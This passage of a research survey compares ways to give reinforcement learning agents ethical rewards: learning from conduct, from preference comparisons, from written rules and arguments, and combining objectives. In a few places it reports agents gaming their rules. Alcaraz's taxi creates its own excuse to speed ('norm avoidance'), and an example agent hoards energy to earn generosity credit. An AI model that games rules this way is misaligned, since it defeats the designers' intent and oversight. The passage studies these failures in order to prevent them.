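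The way the method estimates $P_H$ would also cause a problem with real data. Each extra time that people choose one action over another multiplies the estimated odds by $C/(1-C)$, where $C$ is the assumed reliability of the data. Wu and Lin set $C$ to 0.95, so the multiplier is 19. If 12 people turned left at some point and 10 turned right, the estimated odds of a left turn would be $19^2$, or 361 to 1, and the estimated probability of a right turn would be 0.3%. The method would therefore treat a nearly even split as a strict norm. And if most drivers in the data broke the speed limit, it would reward the agent for speeding.

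### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from human conduct, but it tries to work out what the people were aiming for. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for the best policy. The inverse problem takes a demonstrated policy and looks for a reward $R$ under which no other policy has a higher expected return:

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{demo}}) \ge J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

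Learning a reward is attractive because the reward can apply in situations the demonstrators never met, where there is nothing to copy. But many rewards make the demonstrated behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it gives every policy the same return. The algorithm therefore needs further assumptions to choose among the rewards.

A reward may correctly identify the best behaviour but rank the others badly. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) regard this as a risk of learning moral values from behaviour alone. For example, careful drivers hit neither kerbs nor cyclists, so their demonstrations might never show which is worse to hit.

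Bad behaviour is especially harmful here because the inequality treats whatever the demonstrators did as the best they could do. An impatient driver's speeding counts as evidence that speeding is desirable. Wu and Lin add that demonstrators may not know a better way, and that recordings of people doing the agent's exact task usually come from only a few individuals.

Good behaviour can mislead the algorithm too, because it doesn't show whether people act out of duty or convenience. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, makes this point about an earlier system that derived obligations from observed behaviour. Shoppers who take an item usually pay for it, and people going to the tenth floor usually take the lift. Both regularities appear in the data, although only paying is an obligation.

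Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. Whether someone at a counter has jumped the queue depends on who arrived first, and a reward based only on the current state can't capture that unless the state includes the order of arrival. Wu and Lin suggest that ethics shaping can handle such norms by keeping only recent records of behaviour. That would help when a norm goes out of date, but it wouldn't give the agent the order of arrival.

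### Asking people to compare behaviours

Asking people to compare behaviours avoids part of the problem with demonstrations, because a driver who speeds can still say that the careful journey was better. Comparisons can also cover bad behaviour without anyone having to carry it out in real life. But people disagree, and averaging their answers can produce a reward that represents none of them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handle this by separating what a moral value means from how much it matters. They assume that people in a society nearly agree about which of two journeys is safer, but differ in how much weight they give safety relative to, say, arriving quickly.

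1. Each person compares pairs of *trajectories*, which are records of what an agent did from step to step. For each pair, the person says which one better serves each moral value and which one they prefer overall. Ties are allowed.
2. A neural network for each value learns a reward for every state and action. Adding these up gives each trajectory a total, $R(\tau)$, and the Bradley–Terry model converts two totals into the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory:

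$$P(\tau \text{ preferred to } \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}}$$

Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give 73%. Training adjusts the networks until these probabilities fit the answers.
3. Each group of people has its own set of weights, one per value, which add up to 1. The group's reward is the weighted sum of the value rewards.
4. The program puts each person in the group whose weights best reproduce that person's overall preferences. It then adjusts the weights and networks to fit the new groups, and repeats both steps. It merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
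5. A reinforcement learner starts training on these rewards. Every few hundred steps, people answer questions about trajectories from the learner's recent behaviour, and the program updates the rewards and groups. The learner takes a set of weights as input, so one network can produce a policy for each group.

In one test environment, firefighters have two values. Professionalism means following best practice, and proximity means saving lives at all costs. Suppose the fire's intensity is 3 and the firefighter knows little about the building. Evacuating people at once earns 0.4 for professionalism and 1 for proximity, while gathering information first earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Two groups with opposite weights on these values would reward these actions very differently.

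| Weight on professionalism | Weight on proximity | Evacuate at once | Gather information first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | −0.20 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated 15 people in the firefighter environment, with five different sets of weights. A second environment, in which a car balances achievement, safety and comfort, had 28 people with 14 sets of weights. The team compared the full method with an earlier version that formed groups but asked no new questions during training, and with a rival that asked new questions but formed no groups until the end. These are averages over ten runs:

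| Measure | Groups, no new questions | New questions, no groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences reproduced | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: professionalism judgements reproduced | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: largest loss of return | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: overall preferences reproduced | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: comfort judgements reproduced | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
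| Car: largest loss of return | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The "largest loss" rows measure how far the groups' learned policies fell short of the best known ones, for the set of weights where the shortfall was greatest. In the firefighter environment, the version without new questions predicted people's preferences almost as well as the rival, but its policies were useless, with a loss of 46.7, or nearly one point per step over the longest possible episode of 50 steps. The learned reward fitted the trajectories people had seen but failed in the situations the new policies reached. High accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

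The full method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five. It found only four to six groups in the car environment, which had 14 sets of weights, although people with slightly different weights may agree on nearly every comparison. Sometimes two groups with different weights led to the same policy.

These results required many answers from simulated people. In the firefighter runs, the program asked 11 of them to compare 300 pairs each on 400 separate occasions, which comes to 1.32 million comparisons, or 88,000 per person. At ten seconds per comparison, a real person would need about 244 hours, even without the separate questions about each value. Simulated people answer instantly, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would have to use far fewer questions.

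The simulated people's preferences also matched the method's assumptions exactly, since everyone meant the same thing by each value and gave it a fixed weight. If real people disagreed about what safety is, the method would fit one meaning to all of them and might wrongly represent their disagreement as a difference in weights. It also produces a policy for each group but doesn't determine which one an agent should follow when it serves several groups at once.

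### Judging agents that apply written rules

People can often state a rule more easily than they can answer thousands of comparisons. The chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* in Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis uses separate programs, called judging agents, to apply such rules. Each represents one moral value. After every step, it receives what a learning agent observed and did, and returns a reward between 0 and 1.

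The learning agents were buildings in a simulated neighbourhood that shares energy, and the four moral values were security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability. An action had several parts, such as how much energy to consume, store and buy. In the first version, logical rules label each part moral, immoral or neutral. One rule for sustainability labels buying energy from the national grid moral up to 100 watts and immoral above that. The judging agent's reward is

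$$f = \frac{\text{number of moral parts}}{\text{number of moral parts} + \text{number of immoral parts}},$$

or 0.5 if every part is neutral. Suppose one judging agent labels three parts moral, neutral and neutral, and another labels them immoral, immoral and moral. Their rewards are 1 and 1/3, and the learner receives the average, 2/3.

The labels are easy to read, but they discard information. Buying 101 watts gets the same label as buying 2,000, so a learner that cuts its purchases from 2,000 to 101 gets no extra reward. Neutral parts also don't count, so one moral part out of three was enough for full marks in the example.

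A second version, called AJAR, replaces the rules with arguments that can attack one another. For example, "the agent did not consume too much" counts in the agent's favour. The argument "it consumed more than average" attacks this one, and "it had been short of energy for several steps" attacks the second. The program first drops any argument whose condition is false at that moment. It then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with what remains. If all three conditions hold, the program accepts the argument about the energy shortage, rejects the one about above-average consumption, and then accepts the one in the agent's favour.

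The judging agent then turns the accepted arguments into a number, and Chaput tried several formulas for this. The simplest is the share of arguments that are favourable. If there are no unfavourable arguments, it gives 1 for either three or four favourable ones, so the learner has no reason to earn the fourth. Another starts at 0.5 and moves up or down a fixed amount for each argument. If four favourable arguments are possible, three give 0.875 and four give 1. A third divides one plus the favourable count by one plus the unfavourable count, with a maximum of 1. This formula also gives 1 when no argument applies, so an agent could earn the maximum reward with actions that no argument favours.

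AJAR also offers a choice of ways to merge the rewards from different judging agents:

- The average lets a high score on one moral value make up for a low score on another.
- The minimum makes the learner work on its worst value. But if a badly designed set of arguments can never give more than 0.2, the learner stops receiving useful feedback about the other values.
- A weighted random draw usually picks a low score but sometimes picks another. The chance of picking a score $f$ is proportional to $1-f$, so scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have chances of 75%, 17% and 8%.

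Chaput later replaced this merging with a procedure that follows human preferences when moral values conflict, as the closing chapter of the thesis explains.

### Changing the rules during training

When each moral value has its own judging agent, designers can add or remove a value without rewriting the rest of the reward. Chaput tested this in two sets of runs. The first set started with only the affordability judge, then added sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000. The second set started with all four judges and removed the same three at those steps, leaving only affordability.

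Chaput, Duval and colleagues reported in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning* (2021) that the learners adapted their behaviour to comply as the rules changed. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d'agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023), published in a French-language journal, reports the same result.

Adding judges tests a learner's ability to adapt better than removing them, because the learner has to give up habits that used to earn full marks. With only one judge active throughout, learners scored nearly 1 on affordability and about 0.5 on inclusiveness. A learner whose other judges have been removed therefore finishes on one of the easiest tests, and a high final score would be weak evidence that it can adapt. Both designs switched whole moral values on or off, but neither reversed a rule, for example by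 forbidding something that had been praiseworthy.

The learners' score of 0.5 for inclusiveness may mean that, on average, they were no more inclusive than an agent whose actions had nothing to do with inclusiveness. The formula gives 0.5 when every part of an action is neutral, or when the action has as many moral parts as immoral ones. Chaput describes inclusiveness as harder to learn but counts 0.5 as an achievement.

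### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz, who had worked on AJAR, came to see several of its features as faults. Each judging agent considers its own moral value in isolation, the method of merging their rewards is largely arbitrary, and the learner can trade off the merged reward against success at its task. Alcaraz argues that such trade-offs may suit ethics in general but not norms that an agent is obliged to follow.

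The replacement is π-NoCCHIO, in which each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a program that contributes the stakeholder's arguments about whether a norm applies. In one example, the stakeholders are the police and a taxi company, and the norm is that vehicles must not stop on the road. The company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis are an exception, and the police avatar supplies the counterargument that the exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. π-NoCCHIO works out which arguments stand in the same way as AJAR. Conflicts between arguments that attack each other are resolved by a fixed ranking of the stakeholders.

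If the norm stands and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives −1 on a separate violation signal. The taxi learns two estimates for each action, one for task reward and one for violations. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task return.

| Action | Expected task return | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road for the passenger | 100 | −1 |
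| Drive to the parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it had simply added the two columns, it would have stopped on the road.

Alcaraz trained a taxi for two million steps on a 10 × 10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Its final policy broke no norms and earned 77 of the 79 points possible for a compliant taxi. In a second version, time spent before collecting the passenger carried no penalty. The taxi again broke no norms and earned the maximum, but did so by waiting until evening. Under the rules, a late taxi was allowed to speed, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening always counted as late.

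Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The taxi followed every rule as written, but it had created the excuse itself. An agent could do the same with any written exception whose conditions it can influence. Alcaraz proposes ways to limit norm avoidance later in the thesis.

Listing every exception is also a lot of work, so the pipeline includes an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour once someone has supplied the norm. This brings back the difficulty with learning from conduct, because if drivers regularly stop on the road when they are in a hurry, the records alone can't show whether hurry is a legitimate exception or a common excuse.

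### Comparing the sources

| | Observed conduct | Comparisons | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Recording many people in relevant situations | Many answers from each person | Experts' time to write rules and exceptions |
| What people can read | How often people took each action, or an inferred reward | The weights of each group, but not the networks that define each value | The rules, and which of them applied at each step |
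| Who decides what is right | Whoever appears in the data, with most influence for common habits | The people asked, within a list of values someone else chose | The authors of the rules, and whoever ranks the stakeholders |
| How to correct a mistake | Remove or add data, then retrain | Ask new questions, then retrain | Edit the rule, then usually retrain |

The clearest advantage of written rules is that they make faults in the reward easier to diagnose and fix. Chaput gives the example of an agent that hoards energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and earn a reward for generosity. Its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, but the designer could not tell why from the numbers alone. A record of the arguments would show "stored too much" at one step and "gave a lot" at the next. The designer could then add an argument that cancels the credit for giving after hoarding.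 With a neural reward learned from comparisons, the designer would have to find trajectories that show the problem, collect answers about them and hope that training changed the right part of the network.

However, people can't always tell from the rules what an agent will do. The taxi's rules were short and public, but Alcaraz discovered the evening trick only by watching the taxi. Editing a rule after training also doesn't change the policy unless the designer has prepared for it. In another version of the taxi experiment, the taxi could observe whether an operator had forced the speed limit to apply, and it learned to obey the limit when this happened. Alcaraz notes that the operator could use this switch after training but couldn't introduce a norm that the taxi had never trained with.

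Comparisons make more sense when people can recognise better conduct but can't define it, as with a comfortable ride. They also let people who would never write a logical rule contribute. Observed conduct is the weakest source to use alone, because it doesn't distinguish what people approve of from what they merely do. It could still help rule writers find situations they forgot.

None of these experiments trained agents from two of these sources in the same environment, so we can't tell from their scores which source works best. They also didn't test the question of who decides, since Wu and Lin wrote the rules that generated their "human" data, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose their simulated people's weights, and Alcaraz wrote the arguments for both the taxi company and the police.

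## Combining ethical rewards with the task and with each other

An agent with a task receives a task reward as well as an ethical one, but Q-learning can maximise only a single number, so researchers combine the rewards into one, a step called *scalarisation*. The method they choose determines how much ethical reward, if any, the agent gives up for more task reward.

### Four ways to combine two objectives

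Suppose an agent can follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 7 |
| Nearly ethical | 8 | 9 |
| Fully ethical | 6 | 10 |

Designers have four main ways to choose among them:

- A *weighted sum* multiplies the ethical return by an ethical weight and adds the task return. With a weight of 0.5 the totals are 13.5, 12.5 and 11, so the fast policy wins. A larger weight can change the winner.
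- A *product* multiplies the two returns. The results are 70, 72 and 60, so the nearly ethical policy wins.
- A *lexicographic ordering* compares ethical returns first and uses the task return only to break ties. The fully ethical policy wins.
- A *hard constraint* rules out everything below a fixed standard and maximises the task return among the rest. If the standard is an ethical return of 9, the nearly ethical policy wins.

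The sum and the product differ most when one score is very low. Chaput and colleagues use scores of 0.1 and 0.9 as an example. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.74, which is fairly high. The product is 0.09, because a high score can't make up for a low one.

In one study, simulated buildings that share energy were trained on two kinds of reward, a weighted sum and a product of the same two scores. One score measured how well the buildings avoided over-consumption and had a weight of 0.8 in the sum. The other measured their comfort and had a weight of 0.2. In the simplest setting, the best learner averaged 0.91 on the sum and 0.85 on the product. The product result is better assurance that both scores were high. Neither score can exceed 1, so an average product of 0.85 means that both scores averaged at least 0.85, while an average sum of 0.91 is possible with an average comfort score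 of only 0.55.

Multiplying rewards is unsafe when some are penalties, because two negative scores give a positive product. The result also depends on whether the designer multiplies the rewards at each step or the totals at the end. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with a delivery truck that serves two clients and should maximise the smaller of their two totals. Each delivery earns 1 for one client and 0 for the other, so the smaller reward at every step is 0, however fairly the truck divides its work. To do well, the agent needs a record of whom it has already served.

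Weighted sums are appealing in large part because they avoid this difficulty. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting the totals, so ordinary Q-learning works unchanged.

A lexicographic ordering ignores the size of a trade-off. It would reject a policy with a task return of 100 and an ethical return of 9.99 in favour of one with a task return of 6 and the full ethical return of 10. That is right if the ethical reward stands for absolute duties, but hard to defend if the missing 0.01 is a slight discourtesy. A hard constraint has the opposite fault, since it ignores any ethical gain beyond the required standard. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constraints cannot express an ordering between objectives. A designer could use a constraint to get the same policy as the ordering by setting the standard to the highest possible ethical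 return, but would have to know that figure in advance.

### The smallest sufficient ethical weight

A designer who wants the fully ethical policy can still use a weighted sum if the weight $w$ is large enough. The totals are $10 + 7w$ for the fast policy, $8 + 9w$ for the nearly ethical one and $6 + 10w$ for the fully ethical one. The fully ethical policy beats the fast one when $w$ exceeds 4/3, but it beats the nearly ethical one only when $w$ exceeds 2. A designer who compared it only with the fast policy might choose a weight of 1.5, and the agent would then learn the nearly ethical policy, which totals 21.5 against 21 for the fully ethical one.

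In general, let $J_T$ and $J_E$ be a policy's task and ethical returns, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest task return among the fully ethical ones. The weight has to satisfy

$$w > \frac{J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi^*)}{J_E(\pi^*) - J_E(\pi)} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ that is not fully ethical.}$$

The numerator is what the agent gains at its task by being less ethical, and the denominator is the ethical return it loses. Nearly ethical policies require a larger weight because their denominator is small. If the nearly ethical policy had an ethical return of 9.9 instead of 9, the weight would have to exceed 20.

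### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with task return on the horizontal axis and ethical return on the vertical. The relative weight of the two returns sets the slope of a straight line, and the best policy for that weight is the first point the line touches as it slides in from the upper right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the term *convex hull* for the points that some such line can touch first. A policy in a dent between these points is not optimal for any weight.

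For example, suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle policy is a reasonable compromise because no other policy is at least as good on both objectives. (Researchers call the set of all such policies the *Pareto front*.) The middle policy's weighted total is $4 + 4w$, which is lower than the first policy's when $w$ is below 1.5 and lower than the third's when $w$ is above 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, so maximizing the weighted total never leads to the middle policy. Maximizing the product of the two returns does, because the product is 16 for the middle policy and 0 for the others.

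An agent could also choose between the two extremes by coin toss, averaging 5 on each objective. That is acceptable only if averages are what matter. Deschamps and colleagues point out that a truck that picks one client at random each day treats both fairly in the long run, but each day one of them gets no deliveries.

The fully ethical policy can't fall into a dent in the graph, because no policy has a higher ethical return. As the weight on the ethical reward grows, its ethical advantage over any less ethical policy counts for more, while the gap in task return stays the same. If the number of policies is finite, some finite weight is enough to make it score higher than all the less ethical ones.

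### The guarantee for a single agent

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a proof and an algorithm. The algorithm computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach, finds the two policies on it with the highest ethical returns, and solves for the weight at which the more ethical policy's weighted return overtakes the other's. They prove that the other policies on the hull can be ignored.

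Their test was the earlier game with the garbage in the agent's path, which they call the public civility game. They used ethical rewards of 10 and −10, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later used 1 and −1. The task returns are the same in both versions.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return (rewards of ±1) | Best for weights | Ethical return (rewards of ±10) | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
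| Throws the garbage aside regardless of others | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The ethical weight needed therefore depends on the scale of the ethical reward. A weight of 1 is more than enough in one version and far too small in the other. The near miss again determines the required weight. With rewards of ±1, the bin policy starts to outscore the worst policy at a weight of about 5.5, but at that weight the agent would learn only to avoid hitting people.

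In the ±10 version, a Q-learner with a weight of 0.71 learned to use the bin, and its returns settled at the predicted 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes. This illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it, since Q-learning was eventually bound to find the best policy in such a small game.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. At least one policy must achieve the best possible result on both the normative and the evaluative parts of the ethical reward, a condition that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues link to the maxim "ought implies can". The agent must find the optimal policy, and the ethical reward must correctly describe what is ethical. The game also has only one learner, because the other pedestrian follows fixed rules.

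The numbers of states and actions must be finite too. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount $x$, gaining $x$ in task reward and losing $x^2$ in ethical reward. If the ethical reward has weight $w$, speeding increases the total reward whenever $x$ is below $1/w$, so raising $w$ reduces the speeding but never eliminates it.

The algorithm has already found the ethical policy by the time it calculates the weight, so a designer who controlled the agent could install that policy without using the weight. The weight is more useful to someone who sets the rewards in an environment where other people's agents will learn, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present their method as a way to design environments.

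### Penalties and filters in Pac-Man

A program can enforce a hard constraint by removing forbidden actions just before the agent chooses. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compares this method with a weighted sum and a lexicographic ordering in a version of Pac-Man played on a 5 × 3 grid. The player eats food while one ghost wanders at random. Winning adds 500 points and losing subtracts 500. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghost for another 200 points, but the rules require benevolence and count the ghost as a person.

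A program called the normative supervisor works out from these rules whether an action is forbidden. It can penalise forbidden actions during training, filter them out during play, or do both. After 9,000 training games, Neufeld tested each agent on 1,000 more:

| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
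| Weighted sum or lexicographic | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted sum or lexicographic | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the lexicographic ordering led to the same policy, as the theory predicts when the weight is large enough. But an agent following that policy still ate a ghost about once every seven games. The filter prevented nearly all of these violations without making the agent play worse, so most were avoidable and the agent had probably not finished learning.

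The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that has to turn back at a private road instead of planning another route from the start. The comparison is a little unfair to filters, because this agent had trained without one and learned to rely on eating ghosts. An agent trained with the filter might have found a better plan.

Using both methods gave the best results, which supports Woodgate and colleagues' suggestion that designers both reward ethical behaviour and explicitly prevent unethical outcomes. The agent learns in training to take the rules into account when planning, and the filter catches its remaining mistakes.

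Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as fully ethical, so with a lexicographic ordering the designer can use a penalty of any size. With a weighted sum, a penalty one-tenth the size needs a weight ten times as large, so the designer still has to choose the weight.

Filters need a fallback for situations in which every action breaks a rule. In these situations, the supervisor recommends the actions that violate the rules least. During training, however, it penalizes every forbidden action equally. Neufeld gives the example of a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies only after someone has broken another one. For instance, a driver who causes a crash ought to stop and help. If the supervisor penalizes the agent equally whether it stops or drives away after a crash, the penalty gives the agent no incentive to stop.

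### Several ranked moral values

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the single-agent guarantee to a ranked list of moral values. They treat success at the task as one more value, "achievement", which may not be ranked first. A policy is ethical if it is best under the lexicographic ordering of the whole list.

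In one of their examples, an agent has four actions. Value 3 ranks highest, then value 1, then value 2.

| Action | Value 3 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_3$ | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 47 |
| $a_2$ | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 |
| $a_4$ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 |
| $a_1$ | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 |

Actions $a_3$ and $a_2$ tie on the highest-ranked value, and $a_3$ scores better on the next. Both sets of weights reproduce the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any ranking in a finite environment. They start with the two lowest-ranked values and find a weight large enough for the higher one to take priority. They then treat the weighted sum of the two as a single objective, add the next value up, and repeat.

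The algorithm finds small weights with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints. It fixes the weight on achievement at 1 and minimises the ethical policy's weighted total, while requiring that total to exceed the total of every other policy on the hull.

They tested the method on a simulated car that ranks safety first, then comfort, then achievement. For achievement, the car earns 14 for arriving and loses 1 for each other step. It loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy square. The hull contained 14 policies. A Q-learner trained with the calculated weights learned to avoid every pedestrian and bump. Its task return was 6, compared with 10 for a car that optimized only for achievement.

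However, the weights don't reflect the ranking. Achievement has a weight of 1, and the other two weights are 0.75 and 0.55, though the paper is inconsistent about which of these belongs to safety. Either way, the car loses at most 7.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and at least 11 for driving over two bumpy squares. If it had to choose between them, it would lose less reward by hitting the pedestrian. The problem never arises in this environment because the best policy avoids both, so the algorithm doesn't have to give safety more weight. Anyone who reused the same weights on another map could get a car with the wrong priorities.

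Computing time also rises steeply with the number of values. In an artificial environment with one dimension per value and seven positions along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds with four values and nearly 5 hours with seven. Computing the convex hull took almost all of that time. A designer who later changes the ranking can reuse the hull, which already contains the best policy for every possible order.

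### When people disagree about the theory

A ranking doesn't help people who can't agree on one. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent whose designer is unsure which moral theory is right. The designer gives each theory $i$ a *credence* $C_i$, the probability that it is correct, and the credences sum to 1. Each theory has its own reward function, which scores actions and their immediate outcomes.

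Adding up the theories' rewards, weighted by the credence in each theory, requires a common scale. Without one, the result depends on each theory's units, as Ghasemi and Crowley also object. Utilitarian rewards may count people harmed, while deontological ones may count rules broken, and neither theory determines how many broken rules are as bad as one injury.

Ecoffet and Lehman propose instead that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards. They call this *proportional say* and try to achieve it with two voting systems.

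In *Nash voting*, each theory is a separate learner with the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step it votes for or against each action, which uses up part of its budget. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns to cast the votes that earn it the most reward given how the others vote, so training aims at a Nash equilibrium.

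*Variance voting* leaves no room for tactics. The agent again takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, but the program calculates each theory's votes from its estimated returns $Q_i(s,a)$, after putting them on a common scale:

$$\text{vote}_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i(s)$ is theory $i$'s average estimate over the actions available in state $s$, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of its estimates around that average, over all the states the agent meets. A theory's votes are therefore still stronger in states where its estimates differ more than usual between actions. The estimates assume that the agent will keep following the compromise policy, because assuming that it would later follow the theory's own preferred policy would make the present options look too good.

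### Votes on runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both systems in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In the version with three options, the agent can do nothing, redirect the trolley towards two people, or push a large man into its path. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, and treats pushing as worse than redirecting. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

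| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Redirect the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

These scores have the same spread under both theories, so variance voting gives the same result as the simple average. If this were the agent's only decision, it would redirect the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism was between 25% and 75%. In the experiments, variance voting also chose this compromise when the credences were fairly similar. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the theory with the higher credence put its whole budget on its top-ranked option and won, even if its credence was only slightly higher.

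Nash voting was also insensitive to the number of people in danger. In the classic version, with one person on the side track, the theory with more credence decided the outcome, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. This changed somewhat when the agent faced two trolleys in a row with a single budget, because a theory could save votes for a more important decision. However, training was often unstable.

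Variance voting has a different weakness, which appears when the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Doomsday is never the best option under either theory, but including it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores. Variance voting divides by that spread, which shrinks the difference between hitting one person and hitting five. For that decision alone, the formula implies that the agent redirects the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 89%, up from 50% without the doomsday option. In the experiments, adding the option also changed many of variance voting's decisions from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing, but it had no effect on Nash voting.

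Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of voting, implies that a deterministic voting system cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- No single theory always decides the outcome.
- The system never chooses an action if every theory prefers another.
- Adding an option that isn't chosen never changes the choice among the others.

Variance voting breaks the third condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting breaks the second, but they don't prove it. They conclude that the better system depends on the application. For a real agent, the doomsday result seems more worrying, because almost any machine can take some catastrophic action. A designer could delete such an action by hand in a small grid, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to do this in more complex cases.

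Both systems also rest on the assumption that ethical theories can't share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman mention the alternative of asking people how an agent should act when theories conflict and inferring a scale from their answers. Like the "Kantian" driving penalty, the deontological penalty for pushing the man is finite, so enough credence in utilitarianism could outweigh it.

### Averaging several principles

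*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) uses a simpler method, PriENE, in which every agent applies several principles at once. After each action, the agent checks three measures of the group's well-being: the total (utilitarianism), the lowest individual level (maximin), and the sum of everyone's distances from the average (egalitarianism). As in RAWL·E, each principle's signal is positive, negative or zero, depending on whether its measure improved. The agent averages the three signals and adds the result to its task reward, which represents a fourth principle, egoism.

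Using only the direction of each change avoids the problem of scale, but it ignores the size of the change. If an action slightly improves the total and the minimum but greatly increases inequality, the agent still gets a bonus because the outcome is better under two of the three principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention stricter alternatives, such as giving a penalty whenever the outcome is worse under any principle.

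They compared PriENE with societies of agents that each followed one principle. The setting was a berry harvest like RAWL·E's, except that each agent could collect only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. These are averages from 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Society | Total berries | Most berries | Fewest berries | Inequality (Gini index) | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
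| Egoist | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 42.9 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 37.95 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 35.0 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

PriENE came first or second on every measure except the most berries held by one agent, which is a poor measure of ethical success. Its clearest advantage is over the egalitarian society, which had about the same level of inequality but gathered 16% fewer berries. Its leads on inequality and episode length are very small, and Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and do not report how much they varied between runs.

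They also stress that PriENE outperformed each single-principle society on that society's own aim, with a larger total than the utilitarian society and a higher minimum than the maximin society. But the maximin society had a larger total than the utilitarian one, and the egalitarian society had the highest minimum of all. This suggests that the single-principle agents pursued their own principles poorly, perhaps because their signals ignored the size of each change. PriENE may have done well partly because the agents it was compared with were weak, and a utilitarian agent rewarded in proportion to the total would be harder to beat.

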